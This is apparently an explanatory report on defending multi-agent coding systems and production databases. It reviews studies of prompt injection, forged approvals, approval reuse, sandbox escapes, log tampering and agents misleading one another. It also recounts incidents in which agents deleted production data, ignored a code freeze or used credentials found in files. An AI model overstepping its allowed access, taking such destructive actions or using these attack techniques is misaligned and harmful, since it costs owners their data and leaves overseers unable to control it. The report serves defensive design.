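| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL, with the origin of text tracked between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

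Dividing the tools doesn't by itself stop injection, as the averages in the first column of results show. Protecting each agent individually gave nearly all the benefit, and the very few attacks that still got through all used boundary laundering. An attacker who designed the text to cross between agents would probably succeed more often than this benchmark suggests. In a different test, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents. Four architectural defences cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

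The low rates for newer models also depend on the attacker's goal. Standard tests usually give the attacker a fixed goal unrelated to the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested single agents against attackers whose goals were close to the user's own. Against Claude Opus 5, fixed-goal attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.7% of the time, and attacks aimed at a similar but incorrect result succeeded 3.4% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 0.8% and 13.7%, and the second rate rose to 32.4% within three attempts. A migration specialist should expect requests of the second kind, because a migration with the wrong currency looks much like one with the right currency.

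The main agent's wording can also make a specialist more compliant. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmful tasks, either stated openly or rewritten as routine operations. Across 114 tasks, the rewriting raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5.

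They also put a planning model between the request and the model that carried it out. GPT-4o-mini complied only 6.3% of the time when the planner refused and 78.6% when the planner produced steps, compared with 64.4% when it received the rewritten tasks directly. The models had no tools, and the exact rates are uncertain because the language models that judged the answers disagreed. Still, a main agent that turns a bad request into a tidy plan may remove the signs that would have made a specialist suspicious.

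### Agents that approve one another's requests

The shop could add a reviewer agent and let the specialist apply only migrations that the reviewer has approved. Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties, which this arrangement may not provide. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad migrations and their mistakes are independent, 1% get through. But two copies of one model that have read the same misleading comment may make the same mistake, which leaves the rate close to 10%.

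An agent may also influence the agent that approves its requests, and Parisel's theory includes a test for this. In the worked example, a requesting agent writes the evidence that a deciding agent reads, and the deciding agent can release something to the requester. Each agent's span is narrow enough to pass the limit on individual agents, but the test flags the pair. It also flags pairs in which one agent both influences the other and can approve its access, and linked agents that together reach areas the company wants to keep apart.

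Similarly, the shop's main agent might write the summary of test results that the reviewer relies on. The reviewer then approves the migration and the specialist accepts the approval, even though nobody outside the three agents has checked anything.

A claim of approval can influence the specialist even if no reviewer exists. Liu and colleagues told some models that the planner had "validated and approved" a harmful task. Compliance rose by 11 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16 for DeepSeek, barely changed for GPT-4o-mini and fell by 17 for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. Telling the models to evaluate the task independently had a much larger effect, reducing compliance from 60% to 13% for GPT and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. The specialist's instructions should include that instruction, but 13% compliance is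 still far too high for a production database.

Agents can also mislead one another without using any permission they shouldn't. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave two competing agents an incident each to resolve. Both needed the same limited slot, and each had permission to change the other's incident but was assigned only its own. A fixed monitor and a language-model judge each blocked every attempt to change the other agent's incident. The share of runs in which the other agent unnecessarily missed a deadline fell from more than a third to at most one in 40.

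Neither defence stopped an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to take the slot. The shop's main agent could do comparable damage by wrongly reporting that the running version no longer reads the storefront column. The main agent needs no production permission to make this report, but the specialist may drop the column because of it.

In another of Kanchi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered with the other agent's work in 100 runs, whereas earlier models did so about nine times in ten. In a separate experiment, three older models interfered only when the action was in their list of options, even though the tool remained available when it wasn't listed. The shop could therefore leave production operations off the main agent's list of options while it writes code. This would make the agent less likely to try them unprompted, but it wouldn't protect against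 an injected instruction that named one.

### Approval by a person or by fixed code

One way to address mutual approval is to take the final decision away from the agents. Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), using a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor that could change an email database. They replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. Without further checks, all 24 unsafe tasks went through. Requiring the executor to also pass two checks in ordinary code blocked all of them, even though the validator was still forging approvals.

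One check required a signature tied to the task, and the other consulted a policy on permitted actions. When the attacker had the signing key, the policy alone stopped every unsafe task and the signature alone stopped none. A signature shows who issued an approval, but not whether they should have. The shop's server should therefore look up the merge and approval of migration 112 itself, even if the specialist's request is validly signed.

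The perfect result depends on the right policy. Safin and colleagues wrote both the tasks' labels and the policies, including a separate list of permitted actions that agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A real shop would make mistakes in its policies, and no policy based on permitted actions would detect that an approved backfill writes euros for the Swiss storefront.

In their experiment, when a retrieved document contained a forged approval, the validator let no unsafe task through, but it also blocked 49% of the legitimate ones. These false denials fell to 7% when an extra call to the same language model removed claims of approval from the text before the validator read it. Without such a filter, an attacker who couldn't get a bad migration applied might still be able to delay good ones.

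A person can also provide an independent check when agents approve one another, but only with information that doesn't come from those agents. So the approval page should take the file from the repository and the test results from the pipeline.

### Carrying the origin of a request along

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent with access to a resource that the user who gave the command can't access. By this definition, the shop may have no confused deputy, because both the engineer and the specialist have the right to change production. Yet the request may have come from a forum post. Checking the rights of the engineer who started the session wouldn't detect that, although it does catch an unauthorised employee.

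The usual defense is to attach a record of origin to each request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a person. Together with attenuation, this makes it harder for an agent to claim authority it was never given. But an agent with properly delegated authority can still use it to follow injected instructions, so the record also has to cover the text that prompted the request.

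Peters-Gill and colleagues do this by splitting each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of values. The code that runs the agents rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. Text from tools can be passed only as a value, which is kept from the specialist's planning model. This arrangement let no attacks through in their test.

Agents become less useful when each one uses CaMeL and instructions are separated from values, mostly because of CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separation lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points from CaMeL and another 0.85 from the separation.

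Protecting the sequence of steps also leaves the values used in those steps exposed. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent to give a guest access to a house, using an ID in a recent message. Injected text in the message supplied the attacker's ID, so the agent followed the correct steps but gave the attacker access. A similar attack on the shop could make an agent run the correct tool with the wrong migration number. The server can reduce this risk by accepting a number only if its file has been approved and merged and belongs to the current task.

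The shop's existing main agent is harder to fit into this scheme because it reads the issue report and the forum post before it writes its request. Either text could influence any word of the request, so an accurate record would mark the whole request as untrusted. The shop could rebuild the main agent so that its planning model never reads outside text, but it would be much less work to reduce the production request to a migration number and have code check everything else.

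### The experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect of separation alone, researchers would have to run the same tasks and attacks on a single agent and on a split graph, with the same model, tools, credentials and gates in both. Otherwise, a specialist whose calls require approval might do better than an unrestricted single agent simply because of the approval.

In the shop's case, one version would have a single agent with all 15 tools, and the other would have a main agent with 12 and a specialist with three. The researchers would run both without gates to measure how much the split helps on its own, then run them again with the same server checks and human approvals to see whether the split adds anything to those controls. They would also have to count completed tasks, because an agent could stay safe by refusing every migration, which would make it useless.

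No such comparison appears to have been published. Peters-Gill and colleagues come closest. Their five models completed an average of 71.0% of ordinary tasks as single agents and 71.7% with the tools divided, so there was no sign that the split made them less useful. But they compare attack rates only within the divided version. The single-agent rates in *On Task, Off Track* aren't a substitute, because most of its models are newer and its attacks are different. Liu and colleagues compare direct requests with delegated ones, but without real tools or permissions.

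The experiment would also have to be large. If 1% of attacks succeeded against a single agent and the split halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 4,700 attacks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Until such results exist, the shop should assume that a specialist that accepts free text gives the main agent all 15 tools, and rely only on limits that code or a person enforces.

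## How much protection comes from the runtime beneath the agents?

A check in code protects the production database only if every route to the database passes through that code. The shop gives its migration runner and deployment command to the specialist agent alone, but the main agent still has a shell, which can start any program and open any file that the engineer's account can. If the database login is in one of those files, the main agent can change production without calling the specialist, and the separate tool lists don't prevent it. The protection therefore depends on the runtime, which is the program that runs the agents, together with the accounts, containers and network rules around it.

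### What the shop's two agents share

When the specialist starts, Claude Code launches the `shop-production-tools` program, which holds the database login and the deploy token. Unless the shop arranges otherwise, this program runs under the engineer's account, and so does every command in the main agent's shell. If the program loads the login from a settings file, the main agent can open the same file. If it loads the login from an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts), other programs under the same account can usually read that too. The main agent could also start `shop-production-tools` from its own shell and send it a migration without seeing the login.

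This could happen by accident. Suppose the scratch database stops responding while the main agent is testing the backfill. The agent searches the disk for a working database address, finds the production login and reruns the test there. Every step is an ordinary shell command. The models that Yang and colleagues tested mostly turned to stronger tools after this kind of failure.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined what coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI pass on to their subagents. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the working folder exactly when its parent could. In every product tested, one process could read the environment variables, including secret keys, of another process belonging to the same user. Claude Code's stop command reported success while the process kept running, so an engineer who tells the agent to halt a backfill should also check the database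 to confirm that it stopped.

Other products separate their agents in similarly limited ways. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that a subagent in OpenCode is a child session that runs the same loop and inherits only the parent's deny rules. *Metis* (2026) describes a runtime that can give each subagent its own working copy of the repository. This keeps their edits apart but doesn't separate their network access, credentials or use of the machine.

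### Processes, accounts, containers and network rules

The shop can move the production program further from the main agent's shell:

| Where the production program runs | Can the main agent's shell read the login? | What could the main agent still do? |
|---|---|---|
| In its own process, under the engineer's account | Yes | Connect to production directly |
| Under its own account on the same machine | No, unless the shell can get administrator rights | Send requests to the program |
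| Outside a container that holds both agents | No, unless someone shares the file with the container | Send requests to the program |
| On another machine, the only one from which the database accepts this login | No | Send requests to the program, but not use a leaked login from its own machine |

Running agents in a separate process adds little protection because operating systems mostly grant access by account. A separate account is much better, although many developers' accounts can obtain administrator rights, and permission to manage containers is often equivalent to having those rights. A container gives the agents their own view of the disk, so they can't read files left out of it. But developers often share their home folder with the container for convenience, which can expose the secrets stored there.

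None of these arrangements identifies the requesting agent to the production program. Claude Code runs both agents in one session under one account, so a request from the specialist can look the same as one from the main agent's shell. The program must therefore still check the merge and approval itself. If the shop also wants the operating system to distinguish the agents, it has to run the specialist in a separate session under another account.

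Christodorescu and colleagues explain why these boundaries should not depend on a model. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that a system's protection relies on, and security engineers try to build it from components that behave predictably. Processors, for example, can mark an area of memory as data that must never run as code, which would be a poor foundation for security if it worked only most of the time. Christodorescu and colleagues also warn that checking only the final tool calls can leave gaps. In the shop, a gate in front of the shell might check the command to run the tests, but not what a test script does once it starts.

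The shop could take away the main agent's shell, but the agent would finish fewer tasks. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a runtime that can restrict an agent to actions that it can undo or has bounded in advance. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 programming tasks. Its average success rate under their three-attempt measure was 41.7% with a shell and 27.0% without one. Claude Code with its permission checks turned off reached 59.5%, so the runtime also needed tuning. For the shop, moving the login out of the shell's reach would probably reduce task completion less than removing the shell.

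### Telling a model to ask first

The shop could instead tell both agents never to touch production without approval, which would take less work than any of this. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested such an instruction on three models. All three received the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each model judged each of 150 cases five times. Of 2,250 attempted calls, 2,249 completed and 2,164 produced a readable decision.

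The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of those disguised to get past a check. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable.

Jing counted requests for approval as permission when calculating the 78.1%, which assumes that the agent approves its own requests. That may be realistic for an agent running unattended, but not when an engineer reads each prompt. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026), a follow-up on Linux, reports requests for approval separately from actions. The last two columns below cover 99 operations that the models should have refused.

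| Model name in the request | Disguised operations permitted, counting "ask" (first study) | Operations not refused (follow-up) | Operations the model would run at once (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | 89.8% | 81.8% | 24.2% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 94.9% | 94.9% | 4.0% |
| gpt-6-astra | 100% | 98.0% | 52.5% |

The second model rarely refused but nearly always asked first, so the instruction would work much better than 78.1% suggests if an attentive engineer were present. Even 4% is too high for a production database without one. The follow-up sent its requests through an outside service and couldn't verify which models answered. Some replies also contained text unrelated to the request, so these figures are better evidence about that service on one day than about the named models.

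### Four roles around one agent

Jing compared the instruction with a system that puts most of the control outside the model. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate checks each one, and an executor runs only what the gate or a person has approved. The gate and the executor are ordinary code. An auditor later reviews the log. An agent can send the gate either a shell command or a structured request that names an operation, its full file paths and its arguments. With a structured request, the gate doesn't have to interpret shell syntax.

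The study assumes that an attacker fully controls what the agent proposes but can't alter the gate, its rules or the log. Its benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 normal tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation
- 31 attacks on approvals, such as changing a file after someone has approved it
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file.

Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so the main measure, effective attack success, is the share of the other 117 that the system permitted. It again counts a referral to a person as permission. Jing tested eight variants of the system, and these five show the main progression:

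| Variant | Effective attack success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no gate | 98.3% | 100% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| The full architecture | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, with a check of the file's bytes before it runs | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% after correction |

The gate that checked text stopped 64 attacks that direct execution had let through. The full architecture stopped 15 more, and the sandbox another 27, leaving nine. None of these steps let through an attack that the previous variant had blocked. The effects of the byte check and the sandbox are clear because each adds a single mechanism, but the earlier steps change several things at once. A variant that accepted only structured requests scored 22.2%, but it is a poor comparison because only 18 of the attacks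 could take that form.

The sandbox result matters most for the shop. The sandbox stopped most of the disguised operations by limiting where a process could write, without using any information about agents or approvals. Even so, the full architecture let through almost a third of the disguised operations.

### With the sandbox on and off

The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the model predicted that a different five would succeed. Three of the successful attacks deleted files inside the working folder, where the agent had permission to write. In another, the agent's own temporary files confused the result. The last was a real escape, in which the agent deleted a file on another disk volume, where the sandbox blocked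 writing but not deletion.

A paired test, in which Jing ran the same attacks with the sandbox on and off, gives stronger evidence. In 45 of the 88 valid pairs (51.1%), the attack was refused with the sandbox on and executed with it off. No pair showed the reverse. The sandbox setting also controlled whether the system automatically refused requests for wider access, so the test can't fully separate the effect of those refusals from the effect of the file limits. In a first attempt without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

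A sandbox that limits only file writes wouldn't protect the shop's orders, though, because the migration reaches the database over the network and doesn't have to change any files on the agent's machine. The shop also needs the same kind of limit on network connections, so that the main agent's container can reach the scratch database but not production.

The sandbox also blocked legitimate work, with a raw count of 11 refusals in 54 normal tasks (20.4%). Five of these were read-only operations that the model of the sandbox had misclassified as writes. The remaining six give a corrected false-denial rate of 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). The gate refused no normal tasks. Jing says the sandbox's refusals occurred because the gate allowed both the working folder and the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed only the working folder. The shop could have the same problem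 if its backfill saves progress in a temporary folder, because the gate would approve the migration and the sandbox might then stop it partway through.

Jing also tested what the gate adds to a sandbox on Linux. Of 65 test scripts, 25 had forbidden effects when nothing checked them. With the gate, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may access, failed to prevent eight of the 25 when it enforced the same policy alone. One reason is that a profile granting access to a folder can't stop a program from destroying the folder's contents. The Linux gate can't evaluate network requests, because its analysis covers files.

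Two of the scripts tampered with the experiment's log, which was in a folder they could write to. One erased 47 earlier entries and the other added a false one. The shop's record of production changes should therefore be on a system where neither agent's account can edit it.

Both studies are preprints by one author, who also built the system, wrote the rules and chose the cases. The first used one Windows machine. It tested the models on 150 cases and the architecture on all 313, so their results are only roughly comparable. It also excluded collusion between agents, which matters most here. Despite its title, it tests the separation between a model and the code around it. It gives the shop good reason to put code and a sandbox between its agents and production, but no evidence that dividing the tools between two models helps.

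### Approving the exact bytes, once

An approval can fail even when the gate and the sandbox work. In Jing's first version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. An agent could get a harmless file approved, change it and then run the new contents. In two of seven end-to-end tests, this deleted a decoy file. The corrected system records a hash of the file when the gate judges it. The gate and the executor compute the hash again before the file runs, and a change of even one byte cancels the approval. After the correction, the attack succeeded in none of the seven tests. Across the wider group of attacks on approvals, adding the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

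A later version still let agents use some approvals twice, blocking only 77.8% of such attempts. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%. The executor itself now records each use, so a failure elsewhere can't leave a used approval valid. Each reuse had looked like an ordinary approved action in the log, so Jing found the problem only by trying to run something twice. The log also lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote at once and 31.32% with eight, until a lock fixed this.

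Suppose an engineer at the shop approves migration 112 and the main agent then edits the file to tidy its formatting. The edit may be harmless, but the engineer hasn't read the new file, so the approval should no longer count. The hash should also cover the script that applies the migration. In Eisenach and colleagues' design for build files, a person approves the file along with everything it includes and the scripts it calls, and the runtime stores the hash where no agent can write. Writing the file and running it can then be assigned to different parties, neither of which can do both. Building a program can itself run code, and their design accounts for this too. Similarly, the shop's main agent runs code whenever it tests its own work, so it needs a container even if it has no production tools.

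The same bytes can also have a different effect later. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore ties a single-use approval to the state of the system as well. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer permits the payment. If the shop opens a new storefront after approving migration 112, the backfill may have no currency for that storefront's orders. The production program could compare the current list of storefronts with the list at the time of approval and stop if they differ.

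Commercial products don't always bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes in *Approve What, Exactly?* In four of the eight where they could measure the binding, the action could change after approval. They also built a gateway that writes the approval page from the actual tool call, has the user's phone sign a hash of it and runs only the stored call. In tests, the gateway stopped every substitution and reuse, whereas approval that wasn't tied to the call allowed them every time.

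When the page showed simulated approvers the agent's own description, misleading descriptions succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 3% when the page came from the call itself. But an agent that sent many requests still got a harmful one through 45% to 60% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues tested no real people, so these rates may not apply to the shop's engineers. Using a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation on the same machine, so the shop could use the same machine, which is simpler, provided that the main agent's shell can't alter the confirmation program or answer its prompt.

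### Independent evidence from Progent

Other researchers have found large benefits from rules outside the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the shop, a rule could allow `apply_migration` only for migration 112.

In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work continues. Ordinary code then compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set allows anything the other doesn't. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but requires approval for any that add them. This limits what injected text can achieve by misleading the model that writes the rules. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

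By checking tool calls, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. These results assume a careless user who approves every new permission. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model, but Progent also cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

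These rates aren't directly comparable with Jing's 7.7%. Shi and colleagues planted malicious text and checked whether the agent obeyed it, so some attacks failed before any rule applied. Jing started with a dangerous action that the agent had already proposed. The tools differ too. AgentDojo's are mostly narrow functions with separate arguments, such as sending an email, whereas a shell offers many ways to write the same command. The narrow functions probably help Progent's rules, though neither study tested this.

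Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialist agents, using one set of rules for the whole group. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Without Progent, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the group than against the single agents, and the group completed slightly fewer tasks. The researchers suggest that dividing the work limited how far an attack could spread. The result is some evidence for dividing the work, but the group also used different agent software, which may explain the difference instead.

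How much Progent can check depends on how a team installs it. Running it as a proxy between an agent and its outside tool servers requires no change to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, such as Claude Code's shell. A proxy in front of the shop's production server could reject the wrong migration, but it wouldn't detect the main agent using its shell to open the file that holds the database login. Building Progent into the agent's code would cover the shell too, but its rules would then have to evaluate shell commands, and Jing's text-checking gate let 43.6% of the disguised commands through.

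## Would separation have prevented the recorded accidents?

In April 2026, a coding agent found a token in a file, used it in an ordinary web request and deleted a company's production database. Several similar accidents are on public record. For each accident, this section covers which credential the agent used, how the agent got it, and whether any of the three designs would have stopped the damage.

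### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its production database on Railway, a cloud hosting platform. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published the next day.

On 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. He didn't know that it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send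 commands to Railway.

The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume that held the production database, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the volume also held the backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

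Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Much of the press coverage quotes this reply, but it is poor evidence of the cause. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes an explanation that fits the conversation, which may not be the actual cause. The rule it quoted forbids destructive git (version-control) commands, so it didn't strictly cover a request to a hosting company.

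### Where Railway's account differs

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In both accounts, the agent found a powerful token on the user's machine, and the API treated the agent's request like one from any script. The accounts differ on whether Railway offered anything safer.

Crane wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", with full administrator rights. But Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (which the user can narrow to one environment), and OAuth permissions for outside applications. Crane's token had account-level access, the broadest. Abdelwahab admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

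A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, though. The first three levels limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what it can do there. If the domains belonged to production services, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, and it could probably also have deleted the production volume. So Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation still makes sense.

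The reports also disagree about the recovery. When Crane published his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered all the customer's data, and Financial Express reports that Crane confirmed this. The trade site Techzine says that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, but that is probably out of date, since it matches the situation in Crane's first post.

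Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Deleting the volume through the API also deleted its backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. This may explain why Crane believed they were gone, though Railway's documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were. Railway knew about the difference before the accident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.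 A faulty script could therefore have done the same damage as the agent.

The delay helps under all three designs because it doesn't depend on who holds the token. But it covers only whole volumes, so it wouldn't bring back the shop's storefront column.

### Why a tool list would not have saved PocketOS

Suppose PocketOS had split its agents as the shop did, with a main agent for ordinary work and a specialist for infrastructure. The main agent would have had no tool for deleting volumes, but the agent in April didn't need one because it could send a web request from the command line. The token would still have been in the file, so the main agent could have deleted the volume without the specialist.

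If the main agent had not had access to the token, it might have asked the specialist to delete the volume as a routine repair in staging. To prevent the deletion, the specialist would have had to notice that the ID belonged to a production volume.

A credential broker would have stopped the deletion if it had held the domain token and allowed only adding and removing domains. However, Crane had made the token for a command-line program and had no reason to think of it as the agent's credential. A team that moved only its agents' credentials into a broker could easily have left this token in the file.

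Task-scoped authority does better in this case because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering the file. A token that had expired after the domain change would have been useless to the agent, and so would a permanent token that worked only for domains. Railway now directs agents to an MCP server that issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse one of those tools, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

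If nobody has restricted the shop's snapshot key, a copy that an engineer once saved in a script would pose the same risk.

### A test database that was production

In a July 2026 case, the developer had given the agent a credential, so it didn't have to search for one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes how the developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database on Supabase, a hosted database service, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision.

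The project used Prisma, a toolkit that creates and applies migrations. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow database", a disposable copy in which it replays the project's migrations from the beginning. Prisma empties the shadow database first, without asking for confirmation, and the agent had given it the production database's address as the shadow database address.

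Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. It then began rebuilding the database structure from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables were missing entirely because no migration in the folder included them. The agent stopped and reported what it had done. The developer could restore or rebuild most of the content from backups and other sources.

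The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the beginning of a Reddit post in which the developer says the agent wiped the whole database within ten minutes. The developer adds that weaker models had worked on the same project without doing this. The post doesn't establish that Opus 5 is more dangerous than those models, since nobody knows whether they ever had the same access or ran the same command.

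A specialist agent could easily have made the same mistake. Repairing the structure of a production database is the kind of job a team would give to a migration specialist, which would have had the same login and Prisma commands. Blocking dangerous words would not have helped either, because the command contained neither `DROP` nor `DELETE`. A runner that could only apply one reviewed migration would have been safer.

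A broker limited to approved migrations would have stopped the reset, because it would have had no operation that accepted a shadow database. A read-only login would also have stopped it, by letting the agent inspect production but not empty it. A short-lived token would have made no difference if it allowed any change to the structure of the production database, because the agent needed only ten minutes. The developer had asked for repairs, so the token might well have allowed such changes.

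The toolkit itself could also be safer. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, Madden (2026) mentions what is apparently the same accident and argues that most such losses are failures of tools rather than agents. Prisma 8 compares two descriptions of the database without connecting to any database, so it doesn't need a shadow database. It also runs a migration only if the database is at the exact version the migration starts from.

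Madden cites another accident, in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's settings file pointed at production. He explains that when a tool stops an unattended command with a warning, the error message often names the option that skips the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. He is promoting a product, but the shadow database case supports his argument, because the feature involved no longer exists and so agents can't misdirect it.

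He concedes that no toolkit can control a process that has the production login, since the process can connect to the database directly. Prisma therefore plans a "Migration Runner" that will take a backup and then apply migrations on request, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs a login that can change production. This is a broker, but Prisma has announced it only for databases it hosts, which would leave out a project on Supabase. Anyone with the token for requesting migrations could still request a bad one, unless the Runner or the team checks for approval.

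### A freeze that was only an instruction

The best-known early case comes from Replit, a platform on which people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying the platform when its agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin's social media posts, on which Fortune (2025) bases its report, the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production.

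It isn't clear which credential the agent used, so nobody can say with confidence which design would have stopped the deletion. The deletion does show that nothing enforced the freeze by blocking the agent's access to the live data. A team using a broker could have enforced the freeze by turning off write operations, and a team using task-scoped tokens could have stopped issuing tokens. A specialist agent would have needed the same kind of block, because it too could have failed to follow an instruction to respect the freeze.

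### Kiro and the engineer's role

Amazon disputes the press account of an interruption at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. According to a summary by GeekWire, a technology news site, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

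In its reply, Amazon blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon doesn't say in the reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

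The Financial Times reported a second event, which it said had affected AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two sides disagree about blame but largely agree about the credential. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* adds that, according to employees, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

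Amazon is probably right that the same role would have let a person or a script cause the same interruption. That supports giving the agent less authority than the engineer. Handing the work to a specialist agent that also used the engineer's role would have changed little. A separate identity for Kiro, without permission to delete a production environment, would have stopped the deletion even though the engineer's role was too broad. So would a broker that didn't offer that operation, as long as Kiro couldn't also use the engineer's role.

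Amazon says it has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

Amazon says that in a later case on its shopping site, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. None of the three designs would have prevented this, because the engineer, not an agent, made the change.

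### A deletion by the right tool

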